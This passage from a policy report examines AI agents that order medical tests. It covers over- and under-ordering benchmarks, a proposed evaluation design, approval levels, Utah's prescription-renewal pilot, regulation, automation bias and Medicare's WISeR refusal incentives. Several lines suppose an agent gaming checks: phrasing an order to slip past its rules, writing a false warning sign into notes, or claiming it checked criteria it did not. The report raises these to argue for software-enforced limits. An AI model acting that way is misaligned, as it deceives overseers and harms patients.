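Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate (R = 0.69). A better model may both ask better questions and make better use of the answers, so this correlation doesn't show that any given model would improve by asking for more. The accuracy score covered diagnosis, reasoning about alternatives and treatment, so a needless request didn't directly lower it, although the software did stop a case after too many wrong requests. All of the patients had complex cancers, for which a long workup is usually right. The study was therefore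 a good test for missed orders but could hardly have detected overuse.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks with simulated patients. The highest diagnostic accuracy was 90.7%, but no model passed more than 29.4% of the tasks under a strict rule that requires the correct diagnosis, every necessary action and every question that clinicians had marked as essential. So a model can reach the right diagnosis while skipping much of what a clinician should do. But the rule as stated penalizes only omissions, so an agent that also ordered many unnecessary scans could still pass.

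### Signs of too many orders

The best-known early evidence of overuse is a 2024 study in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 doctors' notes from real emergency visits and asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. Both models caught most of the patients who needed one of these, but they also answered yes for many who didn't, so their specificity was low. On average, GPT-4 was 8% less accurate than a resident physician, and GPT-3.5 was 24% less accurate. Both models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

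The concern remains with newer models. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in 2026, reported strong results for a newer model, but one of its co-authors warned that such models might suggest unnecessary tests. Xi's cost comparison, described earlier, raises the same concern. Neither the warning nor the comparison shows how many orders were unnecessary.

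A simulation study from the Wharton School is more encouraging, since its models ordered high-yield tests first. If that holds generally, overuse would show up mostly in an agent's later orders. An evaluation of the agent should therefore record where each order falls in the workup, because the agent might need to stop earlier rather than choose tests better.

### Why the results disagree

| Test | Patients | What counted as right | Effect of a needless order on the score | Main result |
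|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA, tests | All admitted to hospital | The original record | Counts double in the Tversky distance, if the record lacks it | More blood tests than physicians, no more imaging |
| MIRA, admissions | About half could go home | Clinical criteria | Lowers specificity | Some needless admissions, none missed |
| NOHARM | Outpatients whose doctor had a question for a specialist | Expert ratings | Small, unless the order is harmful | Mostly omissions |
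| Blood cancer cases | All seriously ill | Expert answers on diagnosis and treatment | None directly | Too few requests |
| San Francisco | Emergency visits, including people who needed nothing | What the doctors did | Lowers specificity | Too many admissions, scans and antibiotics |

The results largely follow from how the tests were designed. The two tests that included many people who needed nothing, and counted giving them something as an error, found overuse. The tests in which nearly everyone needed a workup, and needless orders were penalized only lightly, found underuse. Five tests are too few to prove that design explains the difference, and the models differed too. But a finding such as "models order too little" may reflect the patients in the test as much as the models.

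How much a model over-orders probably also depends on the form of the question. A model asked whether a patient needs a scan can default to yes. A model limited to a 200-word plan must leave things out, and one that has to request items one by one may stop once it has a plausible answer. Testers should therefore test an agent that places orders through a hospital's system in that system or a faithful copy, not with written questions.

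The same agent can order unnecessary tests and miss necessary ones, as human doctors do. For example, it might order ten useless blood tests and forget the one that mattered. A count of its orders would show only that it ordered a lot, and a recall score only that it missed something.

### A test specification

The following design combines these lessons. Its numbers are suggestions for a general clinic or emergency department, and an owner should adapt them to the agent's intended work.

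**Cases.** At least half of the patients should need little or nothing:

| Type of case | Number | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients who need a workup | 100 | Missed orders |
| Healthy people, and people with harmless complaints | 100 | Needless first orders |
| Ambiguous cases on which experts disagree | 100 | Whether the agent leans towards ordering or waiting |
| Cases with an incidental finding, half of them harmless | 100 | Needless and missed follow-up |

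The mix of patients in the evaluation determines how far over-ordering can lower precision. If 90% of them need a CT scan, an agent that scans everyone has a precision of 90% and looks excellent. Its precision would be only 20% if 20% of them needed one.

The test needs at least 100 cases of each type. If the agent orders something needless for 10 of the 100 healthy patients, the true rate could be from about 6% to 17%. If it misses nothing in the 100 ill patients, it could still miss about 3% of ill patients in general. The owner should also convert the results to the clinic's mix of patients. If 900 of every 1,000 patients there have harmless complaints, a 10% rate of needless scans among them means 90 needless scans.

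The simulator has to return a plausible result for any test on the menu, including tests that the original patient never had. These results should include chance abnormalities at realistic rates. The normal range for a blood test usually covers 95% of healthy people, so 20 independent tests on a healthy person have a 64% chance of giving at least one abnormal value. Scans should show incidental findings about as often as published studies report them. Returning "N/A" is too lenient, and so is inventing a result to fit the diagnosis, as SDBench does. Each case should continue long enough after the diagnosis to record the agent's follow-up orders.

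**Expert ratings.** At least three clinicians should rate each order as necessary, optional or unnecessary. A study of laboratory ordering has already used an "unnecessary" category. The raters should see only the information available when the order was placed, so that a lucky finding doesn't make a poor order look good, and they shouldn't know whether an agent or a person placed it. The panel should include generalists, since specialists see few healthy people. NOHARM suggests that such ratings are feasible, as its three raters' scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. The panel should also rate any order the agent places that isn't on the list.

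**Pressure and rewording.** Kather's team also ran MIRA with simulated patients who were anxious or convinced they had cancer, and found no clear change in diagnostic accuracy. But accuracy was the main outcome, and an anxious patient is more likely to change what an agent orders than what it diagnoses. A test should include patients who ask for a scan they don't need and others who play down serious symptoms, and should count the orders in both cases. Each case should also be worded in several ways, because all the models in NOHARM did worse when irrelevant details changed.

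The test report should give precision and recall separately for blood tests, scans, referrals, admissions and procedures, because a single average would let a hundred sensible blood tests hide ten needless CT scans. The report should also give the share of healthy patients for whom the agent ordered nothing, and the number of follow-up orders per first order. Optional orders should be listed separately, because counting them as correct would favour agents that order more, and counting them as errors would favour agents that order less.

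**Comparison policies.** As when auditing the agent's score, the owner should run several simple policies through the same scoring. Suppose that 80 of the 400 patients need a CT scan:

| Policy | CT scans ordered | Needed scans found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order everything | 400 | 80 | 100% | 20% |
| Order nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |
| A hypothetical agent | 100 | 72 | 90% | 72% |

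If ordering everything or ordering nothing scores near the top overall, the evaluation is flawed, and the owner should fix it before drawing any conclusions about the agent. Clinicians should also work through a sample of the cases on their usual ordering screen, with its panels and shortcuts.

**Pass mark.** Before seeing any results, the owner should set separate limits for missed and needless orders. For example, the agent might have to match the clinicians' recall to within two percentage points and order unnecessary scans for no more than 5% of healthy patients. Limits this narrow require several hundred cases of each type, because with only 100, chance could easily decide whether an agent passes. The owner should keep the cases private so that vendors can't train agents on them. In NOHARM, the researchers deliberately gave two systems the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly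 on those but much worse on the private ones.

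## Deciding which orders the agent may place without a person's approval

Even an agent that passes such a test shouldn't place every order on its own. A needless blood test takes a few millilitres of blood, but a needless biopsy may cause bleeding or infection, or lead to surgery for a tumour that would never have caused harm. The owner therefore has to decide which orders need a person's approval, and then check whether that approval catches mistakes.

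### Sorting the orders

Four questions help to sort an agent's orders:

- How much harm does the order do if the patient didn't need it?
- Can anyone undo it? A clinic can cancel an appointment, but nobody can take back a dose of radiation.
- What is it likely to set off? The earlier estimates of follow-on orders help to answer this.
- What does waiting cost? Minutes count in a suspected heart attack, while a few days rarely matter for a small lung nodule.

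The answers point to one of four levels of authority: the agent may place the order alone, may place it within a quota, may propose it and wait for a clinician's approval, or may neither place nor propose it. The levels below are suggestions for a general hospital.

| Order | Harm if needless | Can anyone undo it? | Expected cascade | Cost of delay | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat blood count for a hospital patient | Very small | No, but it hardly matters | Small | Moderate | Place alone, at most once a day |
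| Blood test for heart damage in a patient with chest pain | Very small | No, but it hardly matters | Moderate | Very high | Place alone |
| Renewal of a blood-pressure tablet at the same dose | Small | Yes, by stopping the tablet | Small | Moderate | Place within a quota |
| Chest X-ray for cough and fever | Small | No | Moderate | Moderate | Place within a quota |
| Chest CT to follow up a small nodule | Moderate | No | Large | Low | Propose |
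| Biopsy referral | Large | Only until the biopsy | Large | Usually low for a few days | Propose |
| Whole-body scan for someone without symptoms | Moderate | No | Very large | None | Never |

The level of approval an order needs should depend on the reason for the test as well as the test itself. A chest CT for a nodule can wait until tomorrow, but a collapsed patient with a suspected clot needs one right away. The agent should still get approval for the urgent scan, by paging a doctor who can answer within minutes, because urgency doesn't make the scan less risky. When the agent reaches a quota, it should send its next order to a person to decide, so that the quota doesn't block a patient who needs the test.

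Ordinary software in the ordering system should enforce these levels. If they exist only in the agent's instructions, the agent can misread them or describe an order in a way that gets it through.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah agreed to a one-year pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

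The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it and it is on a list of about 190 drugs. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Some drugs on the list, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can still do serious harm.

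A patient proves their identity, photographs the label and answers questions about side effects, symptoms and other medicines. The AI then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Its authority is supposed to grow in phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after the AI has made it. From then on, they check 5–10% of decisions each month.

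Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme was still in its first phase after seven months, so the AI was still only proposing renewals. It also describes a looser second phase than the agreement does, with doctors checking only 10% of cases.

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information instead, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

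The 97% figure is less reassuring than it seems. Second physicians saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their review could raise the figure but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the office also considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records.

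The physicians thought 31% of the AI's clinical escalations were overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would reduce underuse. But if the company adjusts the system only in response to excess caution, approvals will gradually rise, including approvals of drugs that patients no longer need.

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for operating and monitoring the system, leaves injured patients free to sue, and requires the company to cover claims against the state offices involved. Doctronic must report each month how many renewals the AI approved and refused, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. These reports could reveal renewals that were wrongly approved or wrongly refused. But the benchmarks don't include the number of patients who got another 90 days of a drug they should have stopped.

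The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence yet that patients benefit. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for an immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. It has since approved other pilots, including one for mental health prescriptions.

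### What the FDA leaves to doctors

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. Such software must meet four conditions: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must give its recommendations to a health professional, and that professional must be able to check the basis for a recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

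Software doesn't qualify for the FDA's exemption from device regulation if it replaces or directs a clinician's judgment, supports urgent decisions, or is meant for patients. An agent that places diagnostic orders on its own would therefore presumably count as a device, but one that only proposes them may not. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that gives doctors a prioritised list of diagnostic tests, and another that suggests more frequent mammograms or an extra ultrasound because of a woman's history. The exemption also covers duplicate-test alerts, which should reduce ordering.

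So a tool can encourage many extra tests without FDA review, on the assumption that doctors will turn down the needless ones. The guidance doesn't settle who is liable if they don't, or require anyone to monitor overuse.

According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA wanted exempt software to offer more than one recommendation in 2022, but it now tolerates a single one if only one option is clinically appropriate. For a test, not ordering it is nearly always a second option.

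In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and it plans to draft guidance over the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The agency's proposed framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). These criteria resemble the ones used above to sort orders, but they will cover overuse only if a needless order counts as an incorrect output.

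### Federal money for agents in heart care

ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, wants AI agents to work without a person approving every action. Its ADVOCATE programme will spend up to $62.7 million over four years on agents for people with heart failure or a recent heart attack. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes an agent that can rearrange appointments, manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure.

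A second, supervisory agent will judge the risk of each action, including the risk of doing nothing, and either allow the action or send it to a clinician. Health systems that use the agents must still require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. Updoc, one of the chosen developers, plans to use a rules system written by clinicians to check every action before the agent carries it out.

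By the end of the second year, more than 95% of the agent's actions should be appropriate and fewer than 3% of its outputs should contain serious errors. If both rates apply to each action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week could meet these targets while taking nearly 50 inappropriate actions and making nearly 30 serious errors each week. The appropriateness rate also doesn't show whether the agent did too much or too little.

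The later trials should be more informative about overuse, because they will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and collect data on costs and use of services as well as hospital stays and deaths. Liability seems unsettled. The health system controls what the agent may do, so it would be an obvious target for a lawsuit, along with the developer.

### European rules and eye screening

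In the European Union, an outside body must generally assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it is sold, and the requirements become stricter as the possible harm grows. The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee and stop high-risk systems, and it mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Its duties for medical devices had not begun to apply by early December 2026. A new liability directive lets injured patients claim against a software manufacturer without proving negligence if the product reached the market after 9 December 2026. None of these laws lists the tests an agent may order alone or requires anyone to count the unnecessary ones.

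Software that triggers referrals without a doctor's judgment is older than today's agents. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. The manufacturer has said it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses.

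In the main trial, which enrolled 900 people, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, it would refer 87 of them, along with 84 people who didn't have it. These error rates are tolerable because a needless referral usually leads only to an eye examination, but they would be unacceptable if the software booked operations. Overuse is also easy to monitor, since the specialist's examination shows whether the referral was necessary.

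### How well clinicians check

Approval protects patients only if the reviewer turns down bad proposals. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

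Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect the same year, among 457 hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. Good AI predictions raised it by about 3 percentage points, and deliberately biased ones lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians what the AI had based its prediction on didn't clearly reduce this drop.

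The FDA's guidance gives automation bias as a reason for caution. Cooley calls this controversial because the FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, but the two experiments suggest that the concern is justified. Both tested diagnoses, though, so we can only infer that doctors would approve needless orders as readily.

Clinicians can also be quick to dismiss software warnings. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that they overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. In a later study of outpatient clinics led by Karen Nanji, clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts, but experts judged roughly half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

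Clinicians accept bad suggestions yet ignore warnings, plausibly because busy people choose whatever lets them get on with their work. Dismissing an alert does that, and so does clicking "approve" on an order that an agent has already filled in.

### Four hundred proposals a day

If an agent proposes 400 orders a day and a doctor spends two minutes on each, reviewing them takes more than 13 hours. If the hospital gives one doctor two hours, each order gets 18 seconds, which is barely enough time to read it. The record would still show that a doctor had approved every order, and the hospital might well blame that doctor for any harm.

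Sorting the orders leaves the doctor fewer to review. If the agent can place 360 of the 400 on its own or within a quota, the doctor can spend three minutes on each of the other 40 in the same two hours.

Alternatively, the agent could ask for help only when a case is difficult. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare the person supervising such an agent to a school principal who doesn't know there is a problem until a student appears at the office. This arrangement relies on the AI to recognise its own limits, and they argue that AI is much worse at this than at passing exams. A fixed list of orders that need approval doesn't depend on that ability.

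### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose an agent proposes a repeat CT scan for a low-risk patient with a 4 mm lung nodule. Giving "follow-up of nodule" as the reason doesn't help the doctor decide whether to approve the scan. A useful proposal would include the chance that the nodule is cancer, the guideline's advice and what the doctor would do after each possible result. In this case, common guidelines recommend no routine follow-up.

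The expected change in management is especially useful because a reviewer can check it. Software can also check it before an order reaches anyone, and reject tests that wouldn't change the plan. Jabbour's experiment suggests that a persuasive explanation is less reliable.

The screen should also offer "don't order" as prominently as "approve", with a note of what happens next, such as "no scan; see a doctor if symptoms appear". Both options should take the same amount of clicking and typing. For risky orders, the reviewer should read the patient's record before the agent's argument, much as the radiologists in the Swedish trial examined each mammogram before displaying the software's marks.

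Goodman and Morgan warn that too little information can cause patients to be missed, while too much can hide what matters or lead to over-testing. For instance, a doctor given a long list of possible diagnoses has many to rule out.

### When approval does more harm than good

Requiring approval delays needed orders as well as needless ones. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic points out that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. He attributes about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Faster renewals can solve only part of that difficulty, because it includes being unable to afford the drug as well as having no refills left.

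Eye screening provides better evidence. A 2024 trial led by Risa Wolf included 164 young people with diabetes who were due for an eye examination. All of those offered AI screening at their regular clinic completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an examination. Removing the referral prevented underuse. But this was a harmless test that everyone in the trial was due to have, so the result doesn't support letting an agent arrange biopsies.

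A simple inequality shows when approval is worthwhile. Let q be the share of proposals that are needless and d the share of those that the reviewer catches. Let h be the harm of a needless order, including its cascade, w the harm of delaying a needed one, and t the cost of the reviewer's time. Approval does more good than harm when

q·d·h > (1 − q)·w + t

If 20% of proposals are needless and the reviewer catches half of them, h must be greater than 8w + 10t. A biopsy referral would usually meet this condition, since a day's delay does little harm, but a blood test for a suspected heart attack would not. If the reviewer has 18 seconds per proposal and catches only 5% of the needless ones, h must be greater than 80w + 100t, and approval becomes hard to justify for all but the most dangerous orders. It is even harder to justify if the reviewer also rejects some needed orders by mistake.

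An owner can estimate d by occasionally sending the reviewer proposals that an expert panel has already judged needless. Software cancels any that the reviewer approves. If a reviewer catches only 2 out of 40, the hospital should send that person fewer proposals and allow more time for each. Until the catch rate improves, the hospital shouldn't treat that reviewer's approval as a reason to let the agent propose riskier orders.

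## Limiting orders with methods already tried on clinicians

A hospital can also limit an agent's orders without having a doctor read each one. Hospitals, insurers and governments have spent decades trying to stop doctors from ordering so much low-value care, and researchers have tested many of their methods in randomised trials. Some methods work by embarrassing doctors or adding tedious clicks, and these probably won't affect software. Nobody seems to have tried any of the methods on ordering agents in a hospital, so any prediction of how well each would work on an agent is inferred from how it works on people.

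### How much the methods achieve with doctors

*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 randomised trials of ways to reduce low-value care and pools the results of 69. In the table, "audit and feedback" means measuring what doctors order and telling them the results.

| Method | Trials | Change in low-value care (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
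|---|---|---|---|
| Educating doctors | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Educating doctors, with decision support | 4 | −16% (−55% to +37%) | Very low |
| Educating doctors, with audit and feedback | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
| Educating doctors and patients | 10 | −30% (−43% to −13%) | Low |
| Educating doctors and patients, with audit and feedback | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

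The best-supported method, education with feedback, would leave about 77 of every 100 needless orders in place. More than half of the 140 trials concerned antibiotics, while only 17 tested ways to reduce imaging and only 15 tested ways to reduce laboratory tests. Most trials measured the total volume of care. Only 17 measured appropriate care and 14 measured health outcomes, so in most trials a method that reduced needed care as well as needless care could have been counted as a success.

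Kjelle, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions to reduce low-value imaging*, also found that combined methods worked more often than single ones. They suggest this is because clinicians need knowledge, motivation and time to change. An agent doesn't need months to change a habit, so a single well-chosen limit might be enough.

### Lists of discouraged services

The Choosing Wisely campaign began in the United States in 2012. Medical societies published lists of services that doctors and patients should question, such as scans for ordinary headaches. In 2015 Alan Rosenberg and colleagues checked seven of the recommendations against the insurance claims of about 25 million people. Scans for uncomplicated headache had fallen from 14.9% to 13.4% of patients, and heart scans for people with no history of heart disease from 10.8% to 9.7%. Two other discouraged services had become more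 common. Waite and colleagues also judge the campaign's success limited. *Reduction in use of MRI and arthroscopy*, a Dutch study of knee patients, concludes that raising awareness is not enough by itself.

Doctors may forget what is on a list or give in to a patient who wants a scan, but an agent can consult the list before every order. As with the levels of authority, though, it is safer for the ordering software to enforce each item, with a rule such as "no scan in the first six weeks of back pain unless the record shows a warning sign". The software should look for the warning sign in notes that the agent can't edit, or the agent could get any scan by recording a warning sign itself.

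### Defaults, standing orders and hard stops

A default is the option that applies unless someone changes it. Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested a default in a randomised trial involving radiotherapy to relieve the symptoms of advanced cancer. Many doctors ordered a scan before every daily dose, which these patients rarely need. After the ordering system made "no daily scan" the default, the share of treatment courses with daily scans fell from about 68% to 32%.

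Standing orders are a similar problem, because a blood test that a doctor orders "every morning" continues until somebody cancels it. May and colleagues (2006) describe a teaching hospital that stopped its system from repeating a test for more than 24 hours. Over the next year, the hospital did 12% fewer inpatient tests and drew blood 21% less often. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

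Defaults work on doctors partly because changing them takes effort and partly because they look like advice. An agent may well treat them as advice too and accept whatever is already ticked in an order set, but the effort of changing them won't deter it. If a standing order expires after 24 hours, a busy doctor may not renew it, while an agent can place it again every morning for a month. The software should therefore cap how many times an agent can repeat an order, or require a new result or symptom before allowing another.

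Limits of this kind don't depend on psychology. Gary Procop and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of preventing duplicate laboratory tests. A warning that doctors could dismiss stopped 42.6% of the duplicates, while a hard stop, which they could override only by phoning the laboratory, stopped 92.3%.

Hard stops can also block care that patients need. In a trial led by Brian Strom (2010), a nearly hard stop appeared when doctors tried to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed. A hard stop on an agent should therefore pass the order straight to a person who can allow it.

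### Written reasons and comparison with peers

Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help. The study included 248 clinicians in 47 American practices. Some clinicians had to type a reason for each of these prescriptions into the patient's record, which showed "no justification given" if they typed nothing. Others got a monthly email telling them whether they were among the "top performers", the tenth of their colleagues who prescribed the fewest needless antibiotics. The third method suggested alternative treatments.

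Over 18 months, the rate of needless prescriptions fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among clinicians who had to give reasons, and from 19.9% to 3.7% among those who got emails comparing them with their peers. It also fell in the control group, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because those clinicians knew someone was watching. The researchers attributed a drop of 7.0 percentage points to requiring reasons and 5.2 to the emails. Suggesting alternatives had no clear effect. In the year after the trial ended, the rate rose to 10.2% among clinicians who had given reasons, but only to 6.3% among those who had received the emails.

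Requiring doctors to write a reason for an order probably works because they don't want colleagues to read a bad one. An agent has no such worry and can produce a fluent paragraph for any order. Even doctors can fill in a form without changing what they order. In a 2016 study by Geeting, Beck and Bruno, cited by Waite and colleagues, doctors had to enter a risk score before ordering a CT scan for a pulmonary embolism. They did not order fewer scans, and the share of scans that found a clot didn't rise. As with proposals sent for approval, an agent's written reason is useful only if software or a person can check it.

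Peer comparison relies on clinicians' professional pride. A prompt telling a model that it orders more than its peers might still change what it orders, but could reduce needed orders as well as needless ones.

Feedback on ordering rates can work if it goes to the people who control the agent. Denise O'Connor and colleagues (2022) ran a trial with 3,819 Australian general practitioners who ordered many scans of muscles and joints. Those who received letters comparing their ordering with other doctors' later ordered 27.7 scans per 1,000 consultations, while those who got no letter ordered 30.4. That 9% reduction required thousands of doctors to change their habits separately, whereas an agent's owner can change one setting and help or harm every patient the same day.

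### Decision support and the Medicare imaging rule

Decision support for imaging rates how appropriate a scan is while the doctor is ordering it. Joseph Doyle and colleagues (2019) randomised 3,511 clinicians at an American health system. Warnings reduced the number of scans they targeted by 6%, but the total number of expensive scans didn't clearly change.

In 2014, before that trial, Congress passed a law requiring doctors to consult such software before ordering advanced scans for Medicare patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, was supposed to collect the software's ratings with each claim and require the worst-scoring doctors to get prior authorisation. Waite and colleagues report that CMS found this real-time reporting an "insurmountable barrier" and paused the programme, fearing that it would delay care or lead to wrongful refusals. A proposed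 replacement, the ROOT Act, would have doctors declare that they had checked the criteria, and CMS would audit some of them later.

The paperwork that made this rule fail would be little burden for an agent, which can consult a rating tool before every order. But an agent can also claim every time that it has checked the criteria, whether or not it has, so only the audits in the ROOT Act would restrain it. It could also learn which descriptions of a patient earn a good rating, so the tool should take its facts directly from the record, and a poor rating should send the order to a person instead of warning the agent.

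### Stewardship teams

Many hospitals have a team, often of pharmacists and infection specialists, that reviews antibiotic prescriptions and advises or overrules the prescriber. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Peter Davey covered these teams and other ways of improving hospital prescribing. In 29 randomised trials, the share of patients treated according to policy rose from 43% to 58%. Treatment was about two days shorter in the trials that measured it, and deaths stayed at 11%. This evidence is unusually good because it covers harm as well as the amount prescribed. The review also found weaker evidence that restrictive rules can delay treatment and damage trust between doctors and the team.

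Some researchers want radiologists to do the same for scans. Waite and colleagues list the obstacles, which include a shortage of radiologists, payment per scan and the radiologist's limited knowledge of the patient. Radiologists might also be reluctant to refuse a scan that an agent has requested in writing, for fear of being blamed if they miss an abnormality. In a study that Waite and colleagues describe, people reading invented malpractice cases blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it.

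A stewardship team therefore seems better suited to changing an agent's rules than to judging individual orders. It could meet weekly, review a sample of orders and decide, for example, that the agent may no longer repeat a thyroid test within six months of a normal result. To make the same change among doctors, the team would have to persuade each prescriber.

### WISeR, Medicare's test of AI-assisted refusal

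Insurers often limit orders by refusing to pay for them. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior approval until January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 41 types of service, the most common of which is steroid injections for back pain, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

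CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the procedure. CMS has assigned a company to each state and encourages it to use AI. A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The procedure excludes emergency care. Doctors who submit at least 10 requests and have 90% of them approved become exempt.

The companies earn money only from refusals:

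payment = 25% × regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically pays for the service in that area. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed. With a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 5%, a refusal earns $237.50, or $213.75 at the lowest quality score, while an approval earns nothing.

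CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company loses its payment if the request later succeeds, and it can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a company's participation.

### What WISeR has achieved so far

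The first study, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, appeared in October 2026. It compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country from two years before the pilot through its first six months, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Steroid injections fell 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

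*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that, before adjustment, injections fell 7% in the pilot states and rose 14% elsewhere, so much of the effect on injections came from preventing growth.

The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to get approval, or the companies may have worked through their early backlogs. If so, part of the initial drop came from patients waiting for treatment rather than going without it.

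Neprash says the study can't yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". A 15% drop could mean that WISeR prevented many useless injections, or that many people stayed in pain. CMS chose services it considers prone to waste, which makes the first explanation more likely, but some patients benefit from those services.

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* gives more evidence of delay. It describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The letter to the Washington company mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions". In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two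 weeks. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start, and the letters don't show that anyone lost care they needed.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained these letters by suing CMS. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says an earlier batch also contains reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 refusals and an 83-day wait. The number of refusals would be easier to interpret with the number of requests and the share of refusals that independent doctors considered wrong.

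### Why paying for refusals causes underuse

WISeR's payment formula creates the opposite incentive to a detection score, which encourages overuse. Because reviewers earn money for refusals and none for approvals, they earn the most by refusing every request they can without being penalized.

Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests at the prices above, and 200 of them don't meet Medicare's rules. If it refuses exactly those 200 and all the refusals stand, it earns $47,500. If it also refuses 100 valid requests and 40 of those doctors give up, it gets paid for 240 refusals, which comes to $51,300 even at the lowest quality score. The extra refusals are profitable if reconsidering the other 60 requests costs less than about $63 each. The quality multiplier alone would not prevent this, though CMS might detect it and end the company's participation. Nothing so far shows that any company has done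 it.

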